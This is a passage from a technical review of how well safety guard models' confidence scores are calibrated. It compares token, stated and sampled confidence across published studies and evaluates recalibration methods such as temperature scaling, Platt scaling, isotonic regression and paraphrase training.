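| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
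| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Both measures improved for every model, but an AUROC below 0.7 is still modest. The improvement depended on the subject. After training, the Llama model's ECE was 0.041 on new HotpotQA questions and 0.196 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. When the same model was trained on school mathematics instead, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231.

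The same loss would suit a guard model if *y* were the label "unsafe" and the number were the probability of that label, though Li and colleagues did not try this. The choice of levels would matter. With levels from 0 to 9, the best answer for any risk below 5.6% is 0, so no threshold could separate risks of 1% and 4%. With levels from 0 to 100, only risks below 0.5% round to 0.

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, but it does not easily break up the clusters of stated values. Wang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward equal to the correctness score minus the squared error of the stated confidence. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. On a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

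They explain this by the size of the training signal. The push towards or away from a number is proportional to the probability that the model already states it. If a model states 30% in only one response out of a thousand, training can barely make that answer more likely, even where it would be right. ConfTuner's loss has the same form on average, so the same proportionality applies, but ConfTuner computes the loss over all confidence levels at once and doesn't need to sample a rare number to train on it.

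Wang and colleagues' remedy is to teach the model to use the whole range of confidence scores before reinforcement learning starts. They generate 50 responses per question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For a question that the model solves 60% of the time, right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the average across all responses is still 0.6. Because 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, the researchers draw equal numbers of examples for each target value. This training stage improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried.

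In Cacioli's experiment, AUROC improved only when the training data included low targets. The registered plan was to train Gemma on its own success rates over ten runs, using only questions for which its most common answer was right. Nearly all the targets were therefore high, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. After this plan failed, Cacioli added the remaining questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. The trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and it was right in 22.3% and 77.1% of those cases, respectively. A guard model with such scores would flag nearly the same messages at every threshold between 0.05 and 0.95.

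### What repeated runs measure

Sampled confidence is the share of *k* runs on the same message that return "unsafe", so it can take only *k* + 1 values. If each run returns "unsafe" with probability *p*, the standard error of the share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*).

An operator who wants to escalate every message with a risk of at least 2% needs a threshold of 0.02. The table shows how well the share works with that threshold for a message whose *p* is exactly 0.02.

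| Runs | Possible values | Standard error | Chance that no run returns "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0.063 | 90% |
| 20 | 21 | 0.031 | 67% |
| 100 | 101 | 0.014 | 13% |
| 784 | 785 | 0.005 | almost 0% |

With five runs, the lowest score above zero is 0.2, so a threshold of 0.02 means that a message is escalated if any run returns "unsafe". That rule would pass 59% of messages with a *p* of 0.10 (five times the intended limit) and escalate 10% of those with a *p* of 0.02. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 takes 784 runs per message, or 784 million runs a day on the service with a million messages a day.

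Repeated sampling is unnecessary for a guard model that gives its verdict without reasoning, if the operator can read token probabilities. The randomness of a model's output depends on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software draws each token with the probability that the model computed. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.3 and "safe" 0.7, about 30% of many runs will return "unsafe". The operator can read the exact 0.3 from a single run, while sampling only estimates it with noise. This noise raises the expected Brier score by *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, where *p* is the probability of "unsafe" and *k* is the number of runs. With five runs, the increase in this example is 0.042.

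At temperatures other than 1, the share of "unsafe" verdicts no longer estimates the model's original token probability. The software divides the logits by the temperature, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the difference between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe". A token probability of 0.88 becomes 0.98, and sampled scores move towards 0 or 1. At a temperature of 0, every run returns the same verdict. Even at a temperature of 1, sampling doesn't help against saturation, because a guard model that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9999 will almost always return the same verdict in all five runs.

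Repeated runs are more useful when the guard model reasons before giving its verdict. The model then writes a new argument in each run, and the share of "unsafe" verdicts averages over the arguments it might make. For the borderline messages in the earlier example, the expected Brier score would fall from 0.42 with one run to 0.25 with five runs and 0.21 with unlimited runs, the same as if every message were given a score of 0.70.

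Operators who can read token probabilities can get a slightly better score by averaging the probability of "unsafe" over the runs instead of counting verdicts. Both methods have the same expected value at a temperature of 1, and averaging is never noisier. However, if reasoning has moved every probability close to 0 or 1, the two methods give nearly identical scores.

Repeated sampling helps only if the sampled arguments sometimes disagree, which they rarely did in Na's test of a reasoning guard. Cacioli found a similar pattern in trivia answers. Over ten runs, Gemma always answered 48% of the questions correctly and never answered 36% correctly, so its correctness varied on only 16%. These success counts had an AUROC of 0.999, but computing them requires the answer key. An operator without labels can see only whether the runs agree, and they can agree on a wrong verdict.

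### Sampling the monitored model instead

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also uses repeated sampling, but it samples the assistant's reply rather than the judge's verdict. After its first few tokens, a reply could still continue in many ways, some of them unsafe. The goal is to estimate the probability that the finished reply will be unsafe, so that a service can stop it early.

ProbGuard's training targets come from repeated sampling. The assistant writes 5 to 15 tokens of a reply, and 16 continuations are then sampled at a temperature of 1. A separate judge model labels each finished reply, and the target is the share labelled unsafe, so 4 unsafe replies out of 16 give a target of 0.25. ProbGuard learns to predict this share from the user's prompt and the assistant's 50 most probable tokens at each step so far. The sampling takes a lot of compute, but it is needed only during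 training.

Sampling a guard model's verdicts measures a different kind of uncertainty from sampling an assistant's replies. If a guard model labels a finished reply "unsafe" in 25% of its runs, the figure describes the guard model's inconsistency, because the reply is fixed. ProbGuard's 0.25 describes how often the assistant would go on to write something unsafe.

The noise follows the formula for repeated runs, falling with the square root of the number of continuations. The typical error of the share, measured against a reference of 128 continuations, was 0.101 with 8 continuations and 0.071 with 16, a ratio of almost exactly √2. With 16, the safe-or-unsafe decision differed from the reference for 3.6% of items.

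The judge's errors also limit accuracy. On one test set, it recognized 94.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly labelled 5.8% of safe ones as unsafe. If these rates applied to every prompt, a prompt that never leads to an unsafe reply would have an average target of 0.058. ProbGuard could then match its targets perfectly and still score such a prompt above a threshold of 0.02.

### Comparing the three signals on the same items

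Hu's Safety-Flag study, from July 2026, compares token probability, stated confidence and sampled confidence on identical safety items. It combines seven public benchmarks with about 200 items each, half of them harmful:

- BeaverTails, with pairs of prompts and responses
- XSTest, with harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones
- Ethics, with descriptions of everyday actions that are moral or immoral
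- WildGuard, with prompts that include jailbreak attempts
- Aegis, with interactions sorted by a detailed list of harms
- ToxiChat, with offensive and harmless dialogue from Reddit
- ToxiGen, with statements about social groups, many of them hostile without using slurs

Hu converted all the original labels to "flag" or "do not flag". Six general-purpose models then chose A (flag) or B (do not flag) for each item and rated their confidence from 1 to 10 in the same answer. Hu took the token score from the probabilities of A and B, and the sampled score from the agreement among five generations per item.

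In the table, lower is better for both ECE and AURC. A signal that ranked the verdicts at random would have an expected AURC equal to the model's overall error rate, shown in the last column.

| Model | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AURC, token | AURC, stated | AURC, sampled | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 | 0.136 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 | 0.173 |
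| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 | 0.205 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 | 0.255 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 | 0.464 |

For all six models, stated confidence had the lower ECE and token probability had the lowest AURC. Sampled confidence was the worst at ranking mistakes, except on OLMo, where it nearly tied with stated confidence. Its ranking was only slightly better than random order.

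The stated confidences were probably better calibrated because they were less extreme. Average accuracy was 74%, and the ECE figures imply that the stated confidences averaged at most about 85%. If the token scores were too high throughout the range, they averaged about 94%.

OLMo's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.040, the best in the table, but its AURC was 0.305, close to the 0.322 of a random ranking.

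A plausible reason for the weakness of sampled confidence is that it produces many ties. With five runs and two options, the majority can have only three, four or five votes. If a model gives its verdict a token probability of 0.99, all five runs agree 95% of the time. Most items then tie at full agreement, and the score can't separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones among them. More runs would break some of these ties, but if the model answers without reasoning, the ranking would only approach that of the token probability.

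### Recall at a strict false-alarm rate

Coarse scores reduce detection most when an operator can tolerate very few false alarms. *Reasoning's Razor* compares token and stated scores obtained with identical prompts from QwQ-32B, which was not fine-tuned as a guard. With reasoning off and a 1% false-alarm rate, the model caught 30.6% of unsafe items using token scores but only 10.0% using stated scores. On the service with 1,000 unsafe messages a day, that would mean catching 306 rather than 100. With reasoning on, the gap nearly closed.

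The average obscures a sharp difference between prompts and responses. Stated confidence caught at least some unsafe items in all four sets of user prompts but none in any of the five sets of responses. For XSTest responses, recall was 94.9% with token scores and zero with stated confidence.

When a model states only a few distinct confidence values, recall at a low false-alarm rate can fall to zero. Suppose a model states "unsafe, 95%" for 60% of unsafe items and 2% of safe ones, and never states a higher number. If the false-alarm rate can be at most 1%, a threshold of 95% flags too many safe items, and any higher threshold flags nothing. Recall is therefore zero, although the ratings separate the two groups quite well. Token scores for the same items would usually differ by small amounts, so a threshold could flag some of them without flagging all of them.

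Consistent with this explanation, the experiment also found that token and stated scores ranked items similarly overall, with an average rank correlation above 0.8 (1 means an identical order). The difference in recall came from the top of the ranking, where a strict threshold lies and the stated scores cluster.

The QwQ result is compatible with Hu's finding that stated confidence is better calibrated, because the two studies measured different properties. Hu's ECE figures measure calibration, while AURC and recall at a fixed false-alarm rate depend on the order of the items, and token probability did better on both of these metrics. Token scores are the better starting point for escalation, because recalibration can correct scores that are too high but can't separate items that have the same stated confidence.

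### How the prompt can change the winner

Comparisons of this kind also depend on where the researcher measures the token probability. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of factual questions, giving 20 combinations. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured the answer's token probability.

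In one version, that text was only the question. In another, it was the full prompt that had produced the answer and the stated confidence. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability in the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers better than token probability read after the bare question, but worse than token probability read in the original prompt. On AUROC, the better signal changed between the two readings in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the statistical uncertainty was small enough to tell which signal was better in both. On ECE, it also changed in 8 combinations.

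The two token scores have nearly equal ECE values, so their errors are about the same size on average, but the errors run in opposite directions. After the bare question, the average token probability was 0.149, and it was below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. In the original prompt, it was 0.732, and it was above the accuracy in all 20.

Most of the change came from the instruction. Adding a request for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, turned the average AUROC advantage of stated confidence into a slight disadvantage. Adding a confidence request to a guard model's prompt may therefore change its token scores too, so the operator has to set the threshold using the new prompt.

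Hu and the Apple researchers both measured token probabilities using the prompt that asked for the verdict and the confidence. That choice favored token probability in Kim and Kang's experiment, but it is also the natural choice for an operator, because the service runs that prompt.

Safety verdicts may be less sensitive to this choice than free-text answers, because a guard model picks from fixed labels, as in a multiple-choice test. When Kim and Kang repeated the comparison in multiple-choice format, AUROC shifted by only 0.043 on average, and the shift never changed which signal ranked better. The shift in ECE stayed large for one of the five models. Hu's ranking result is therefore more likely than the ECE result to hold under other prompts. In Kim and Kang's free-text experiments, stated confidence had the higher ECE, the reverse of what Hu found.

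### Fine-tuned guard models

Safety-Flag also covers four dedicated guard models, but Hu scored them only by token probability. The comparison leaves out the Ethics benchmark because everyday moral judgements fall outside the guards' policies.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Share of harmful items missed | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 |
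| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 |

All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model and had a lower ECE. Part of WildGuard's and Aegis's lead comes from training data that overlap with the benchmarks of the same names. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which helps explain why it missed half of the harmful items. Its confidence was also worse at separating its mistakes from its correct answers than that of the general-purpose models on average.

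It is unknown whether these guards could state a useful confidence. The QwQ comparison did not include a fine-tuned guard either, and the experiments with ConfTuner, Gemma and the three reasoning models all used question answering or mathematics. A guard model trained to answer with one of two words may ignore a request for a number, or write one that it was never trained to match to its accuracy.

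The closest evidence is the ProbGuard study, which compared stated confidence with several ready-made guards. On one of the three test sets, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.169 after ten tokens of a Qwen3-8B reply, compared with 0.154 for ShieldGemma and 0.420 for Llama Guard 3. But Huang and colleagues measured these errors against the share of continuations that would turn out unsafe. Llama Guard 3 was trained to judge existing text, so its large error here is weak evidence about the calibration of its verdicts on finished replies.

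## Recalibrating the scores

After training, recalibration fits a mapping that turns a guard model's raw scores into better probabilities without changing the model. Most methods fit this mapping on a calibration set of labelled items held out from training. Current guard models still need this step, and a larger model is not always better calibrated. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, ShieldGemma's ECE was 19.8% with 2 billion parameters, 11.9% with 9 billion and 16.1% with 27 billion.

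### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the difference *d* between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits by a single number *T*, the temperature:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/*T*))

A temperature above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. The operator usually picks the temperature that gives the lowest log score on the calibration set.

Suppose a message has a difference *d* of 6, which gives a raw score of 0.998. Dividing *d* by a temperature of 3 lowers the score to 0.88, and a temperature of 6 lowers it to 0.73. Dividing by a positive number never changes the sign of *d*, so every score stays on the same side of 0.5. The messages also stay in the same order.

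But scaling changes which messages cross a fixed threshold of 0.9. Without scaling, a message needs a difference of at least 2.2 to reach it. At a temperature of 3 it needs 6.6, so the message in the example is no longer blocked. To keep blocking the same messages, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.675. If the operator chose 0.9 to block only messages that are at least 90% likely to be unsafe, 0.9 is still the right threshold, because the operator was blocking too many messages with the raw scores.

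### Platt scaling and the lean towards one verdict

Temperature scaling corrects scores that are too extreme in both directions, but it doesn't correct a guard model's bias towards flagging. Suppose all of a guard model's logit differences are too high by 2. Messages with a difference of 1 get a score of 0.73, but only 27% of them are unsafe. A temperature above 1 can lower their score towards 0.5, but not below it. Messages with a difference of −1 get a score of 0.27, but only 5% of them are unsafe. The same temperature would raise their score, making the error worse.

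Platt scaling adds an offset *b* to the slope *a*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*·*d* + *b*)))

Temperature scaling is the special case with *a* = 1/*T* and *b* = 0. In the example, a slope of 1 and an offset of −2 give the correct probabilities, 0.27 and 0.05. The first group now falls below 0.5, so its verdict at that threshold changes. The order of the messages stays the same as long as the slope is positive.

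Fitting each method to the 1,000 invented items used earlier to explain ECE shows how the methods differ. Temperature scaling gives a temperature of 1.67, and Platt scaling gives a slope of 0.57 and an offset of −0.40. The last column shows isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an observed frequency.

| Raw score | Share unsafe | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
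|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| ECE | – | 0.062 | 0.024 | 0 |

The raw scores had an ECE of 0.095. These figures come from the items used for fitting, so they favor the more flexible methods. Isotonic regression automatically gets an ECE of 0 on those items, but its error would be larger on new ones.

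Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so a few hundred labelled items can be enough if both classes are well represented. With *u* unsafe and *s* safe items, the standard error of the offset is at least about √(1/*u* + 1/*s*). For a calibration set of 1,000 items with only 10 unsafe ones, this is 0.32. An offset that is too high by that amount inflates the odds of "unsafe" by more than a third for every message.

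*NEXUS* (2026) reports that Platt scaling reduced ECE from 0.085 to 0.013 for a classifier that scores the risk of an AI agent's actions. However, the test set had only 128 synthetic items, which is far too few to measure an error that small.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It groups the calibration items with the merging procedure that Dimitriadis and colleagues use to bin reliability diagrams, and uses each group's observed frequency as its new score.

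The staircase can follow shapes that a single smooth curve can't, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that it needs more data to avoid overfitting. In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) gives a bound on the staircase's expected calibration error that shrinks with the cube root of the number of items, so halving the bound takes eight times as many labels. For a method with a fixed number of parameters, halving the estimation error takes about four times as many.

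Isotonic regression is least reliable at the ends of the score range, where thresholds often lie. If the 15 highest-scoring calibration items are all unsafe, they and all future items in that range get a probability of exactly 1. Every item scoring below the lowest-scoring unsafe one gets exactly 0. A single safe item given 1, or unsafe item given 0, in live traffic would then make the log score infinite.

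Kotte compared isotonic regression with temperature scaling on a task unrelated to safety, predicting when a small model would misread a photo search query. With 22,500 calibration items, ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.03 with isotonic regression and to 0.08 with temperature scaling. Both results were measured on the calibration set itself, which favors isotonic regression. Kotte attributes the gap to a miscalibration curve that rises in some places and falls in others, but isotonic regression can't follow such a curve either. A more likely cause is that the raw score was an average of differences between token probabilities, so its midpoint did not have to correspond to even odds. Platt scaling, which includes an offset, might have closed much of the gap, but Kotte did not test it.

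### Methods that need no labels

Contextual calibration estimates a guard model's lean from its reaction to a message without content, such as a single space. It divides the probability of each label by the probability that label gets for the blank message, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In terms of logits, it subtracts the blank message's difference *d*₀ from every other difference:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*d* − *d*₀)))

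Batch calibration estimates the lean from unlabelled traffic instead. If *b* is the average probability of "unsafe" over a batch of messages, it subtracts the corresponding log odds:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*d* − ln(*b* / (1 − *b*)))))

Both methods are Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an offset estimated without labels, so they can shift the scores but can't make them less extreme. Both also rely on an assumption that is doubtful for guard models.

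Contextual calibration assumes that a blank message should get even odds. That is reasonable when a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, but a guard model should label a blank message safe because it is harmless. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, which corresponds to a difference of −5.3. Contextual calibration therefore adds 5.3 to every difference, which raises a prompt's raw score of 0.01 to 0.67.

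Batch calibration assumes that the batch contains about as many unsafe messages as safe ones. On the service where 0.1% of messages are unsafe, the scores of a perfectly calibrated guard model would average 0.001. Batch calibration would correct for the rarity of unsafe messages as if it were a bias towards "safe", adding 6.9 to every difference. A message with a 1% chance of being unsafe would then score 0.91.

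### One temperature for every dataset

Liu and colleagues tested three of these methods on the nine guard models in their audit. They fitted one temperature per model on XSTest, which has 450 prompts, and applied that temperature to all the other datasets, because most of those had no separate calibration set. They used a single space as the blank message for contextual calibration, and each whole test set as the batch for batch calibration. The table shows the average ECE in percent, over seven prompt datasets and four response datasets.

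| Guard model | Prompts, raw | Prompts, temperature | Prompts, contextual | Responses, raw | Responses, temperature | Responses, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
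| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

The borrowed temperature improved calibration slightly, by an average of 0.6 percentage points on prompts and 1.4 on responses. It worsened the calibration of MD-Judge, which had not been overconfident. Contextual calibration lowered the ECE of five of the six guard models on prompts but raised it for seven of the nine on responses.

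The results on prompts are weaker than these averages suggest. The researchers fitted the temperatures on XSTest, which is one of the seven sets. Two others contain only unsafe prompts, so any method that pushes scores towards "unsafe" looks good on them. Contextual calibration pushes scores that way for five of the six models. On the other four sets, the temperatures fitted on XSTest made no difference on average. Contextual calibration clearly helped only two models there, the original Llama Guard and the defensive Aegis-Guard, and it raised WildGuard's average ECE from 21% to 36%.

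The size of the shift explains much of the rise in ECE on responses. For five guard models, the blank message moved every difference by more than 2 towards "unsafe", and each model's ECE rose by at least 6 points. For the other four, the shift was at most about 1.3 in either direction, and the change in ECE ranged from −7 to +2 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that a blank text gives a poor estimate of the lean when the input is an exchange of several sentences.

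Batch calibration raised the average ECE of all six models on prompts. The effect depends on the mix of labels. For responses, MD-Judge's ECE fell slightly on the three sets in which about half are unsafe, but rose from 7.7% to 22.9% on the WildGuard set, where only 17% are.

### Fitting on matching data

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures for three guard models on 100 items from WildGuard's training data and tested them on WildGuard's test set. The table shows the ECE in percent.

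| Guard model | Items judged | Raw | Fitted on XSTest | Fitted on WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompts | 28.6 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Prompts | 26.8 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama Guard | Responses | 14.2 | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Responses | 12.8 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Responses | 11.1 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

A hundred labels from the target dataset improved calibration far more than 450 labels from a different dataset, XSTest. The temperature fitted on XSTest worsened the calibration of Llama Guard 2 and 3 when they classified responses.

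Hu reports much larger gains for the six general-purpose moderators in Safety-Flag. Hu pooled the items from all seven benchmarks, fitted one temperature per model on a random half, and tested it on the other half. This cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The table shows averages over 20 random splits.

| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
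| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

Most of these models are now about as well calibrated as the test can show. With roughly 700 test items, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance.

Matching data explains part of the contrast with the guard models, since Hu's two halves contain the same benchmarks in the same proportions. It can't be the whole explanation, because matching data cut the Llama Guards' ECE by only 18% to 30%. At least three other differences probably contributed:

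- Hu measured ECE on the pooled items, where scores that are too high on one benchmark can cancel scores that are too low on another. Liu and colleagues measured it on each dataset separately.
- Liu and colleagues allowed no temperature above 5, and five of Hu's six models needed a higher one.
- The Llama Guards lean towards "safe". On WildGuard's prompts, the original Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts were right about 93% of the time and its "safe" verdicts only about 67%. One temperature has to soften both by the same rule.

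The same limit probably explains Llama-3.1-8B's result in Hu's table. The model flagged 85% of benign items, so only about 52% of its flags were right. Even after scaling with a temperature of 9.0, its ECE was more than twice that of any other model. Hu did not test an offset, which would be the natural next step. The experiment also left out the four dedicated guards, so it does not show how much they would gain.

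*UniGuard* tests recalibration on unfamiliar kinds of input. It trains a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters on prompts, conversations and records of AI agents' actions, then tests it on three benchmarks with new formats or policies. The average ECE was 30.0% without calibration, 18.5% with a temperature fitted on held-out training data, and 15.3% with contextual calibration, which did better than temperature scaling in this case. Thermometer, which trains a small extra model to predict a suitable temperature for each task, reached an average of 10.3%. Changing the guard model's own training gave the lowest ECE, 7.9%. This training presented the same case in several formats and penalized the model when its confidence in one format exceeded the average probability it gave the correct label in the others.

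### When no temperature is enough

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) shows how much the offset can matter. Shen tested the stated confidence of eleven small models on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, with 200 calibration questions for each set.

The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, answered 25.5% of the science questions correctly but usually stated high confidence. Its ECE was 0.687 before recalibration, 0.262 with temperature scaling and 0.030 with Platt scaling. Shen chose the temperature that minimized ECE itself on the calibration questions, which favored temperature scaling in this comparison.

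Shen also proves that no temperature could have done much better. If all confidences are above 0.5, they stay above 0.5 at any temperature, and so does their average. Because ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, it must exceed 0.245 when accuracy is 25.5%. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the temperature search reached its upper limit of 100 and the ECE ended close to this floor.

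The same floor applies to a guard model that scores every message in a group above 0.5 when fewer than half of them are unsafe.

Platt scaling brought the small Gemma model's confidence in line with its accuracy, but the confidence was still not useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for that task was 0.516, close to guessing, so most answers get a recalibrated score near the model's overall accuracy of about one in four.

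Shen's results also help explain why temperatures fitted elsewhere improve calibration so little. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Excluding combinations of model and question set where the temperature search hit its limit, the average ECE was 0.157 with one temperature shared by all models and both question sets, and 0.072 with a separate temperature for each combination. An operator should therefore refit the mapping for each guard model and each use.

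### Training on paraphrases

A guard model's score can also change when the wording of a text changes but its meaning does not. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports an example in which the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" got a 0.98 probability of being safe, while another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", got 0.41. Recalibration cannot make these two scores equal without also making every score between them equal.

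One remedy is to fine-tune the guard model to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. A language model writes the paraphrases and discards those that change the meaning. The training target comes from the guard model's own scores, so the method needs no safety labels. The target is the 25th percentile of the safety scores if a few paraphrases are rated much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few are rated much less safe, and about the 40th otherwise. Training reduces the average distance between the scores and the target.

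In a validation test, about 36% of the sentence pairs the filter accepted at its basic setting were not close paraphrases. Stricter settings did better.

Pinneri and Louizos trained six guard models this way and measured ECE on BeaverTails, with and without temperature scaling.

| Guard model | Raw | Temperature scaling | Paraphrase training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.120 |
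| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.118 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.484 | 0.322 | 0.428 | 0.220 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.484 | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.237 |

The combination gave the lowest ECE for five of the six models. The sixth, Granite Guardian 2B, had its lowest ECE when unmodified. Both Granite models started out well calibrated, and paraphrase training made them underconfident, so their best temperatures afterwards were below 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends temperature scaling for every encoder-based classifier. Generative models have a different architecture, and the Granite results show that an operator should compare ECE on fresh items before and after temperature scaling instead of applying it by default.

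Like Liu and colleagues, Pinneri and Louizos capped the temperature at 5. Four of the six original models (both Llama Guards and both ShieldGemmas) ended exactly at the cap, so a higher limit would probably have lowered their ECE further.

Paraphrase training also raised accuracy for all six models, for example from 68.4% to 71.6% for the smaller Llama Guard. Temperature scaling left every model's accuracy unchanged because it cannot move a score across 0.5. For ShieldGemma 2B, it moved many items whose verdicts were already stable across paraphrases into the uncertain range, between 0.25 and 0.75. The share of uncertain items with at least one paraphrase on the other side of 0.5 therefore fell from 51% to 3%, which made verdicts appear more consistent even though none had changed.

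### What no monotone mapping can repair

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive slope and isotonic regression are monotone, meaning a higher raw score never gets a lower new score. Contextual and batch calibration are monotone too if the operator applies the same shift to all items. This limits how much any of these methods can improve escalation.

The first limit is that a strictly increasing mapping can't fix poor ranking. Every threshold on the new scores flags exactly the same items as some threshold on the old ones, so the operator can't get a better combination of recall and false-alarm rate by recalibrating. If a guard model scores a harmless chemistry question above a real threat, every threshold that catches the threat also flags the question. AUROC also stays the same. Temperature scaling also preserves AURC and the error rate that remains after reviewers take the least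 confident half of the items. An offset can change both, because it moves some scores across 0.5, which alters verdicts and the order of confidence.

The second limit is that recalibration can't separate tied scores, because a mapping gives equal scores the same new value. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two older general-purpose models for the probability that an email was phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 distinct values and GPT-4o only 10. They chose thresholds on validation emails, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1%. On the test emails, Claude's false-alarm rate was 4.0% and its recall was 93.8%, whether they used raw scores, temperature scaling or isotonic regression. With so few values, all three methods put the threshold in the same gap between values.

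Finer scores improved classification where recalibration could not. When Bista and colleagues averaged three randomly sampled GPT-4o runs instead of using one, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105. With a threshold on the raw scores, the false-alarm rate fell from 3.6% to 1.9% and recall rose from 87.2% to 88.2%.

Isotonic regression can add ties between scores. In Shen's experiments, it merged an average of about 20 confidence levels into 5, and in the worst cases into one, while Platt scaling kept every level. For an operator who expects to move the threshold later, keeping those levels can matter more than a slightly lower ECE.

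Recalibration can only partly repair saturated scores. If the operator stored the logit differences, temperature scaling can spread crowded scores out. For example, differences of 10 and 15 give almost identical raw scores, but at a temperature of 5 they give 0.88 and 0.95. If the software stored only probabilities and rounded both to 1, no mapping can recover their order. Temperature scaling also adds no information about which messages are doubtful. When a guard model's reasoning leaves it nearly certain about every message, its scores form two clusters, and temperature scaling only moves the clusters closer together.

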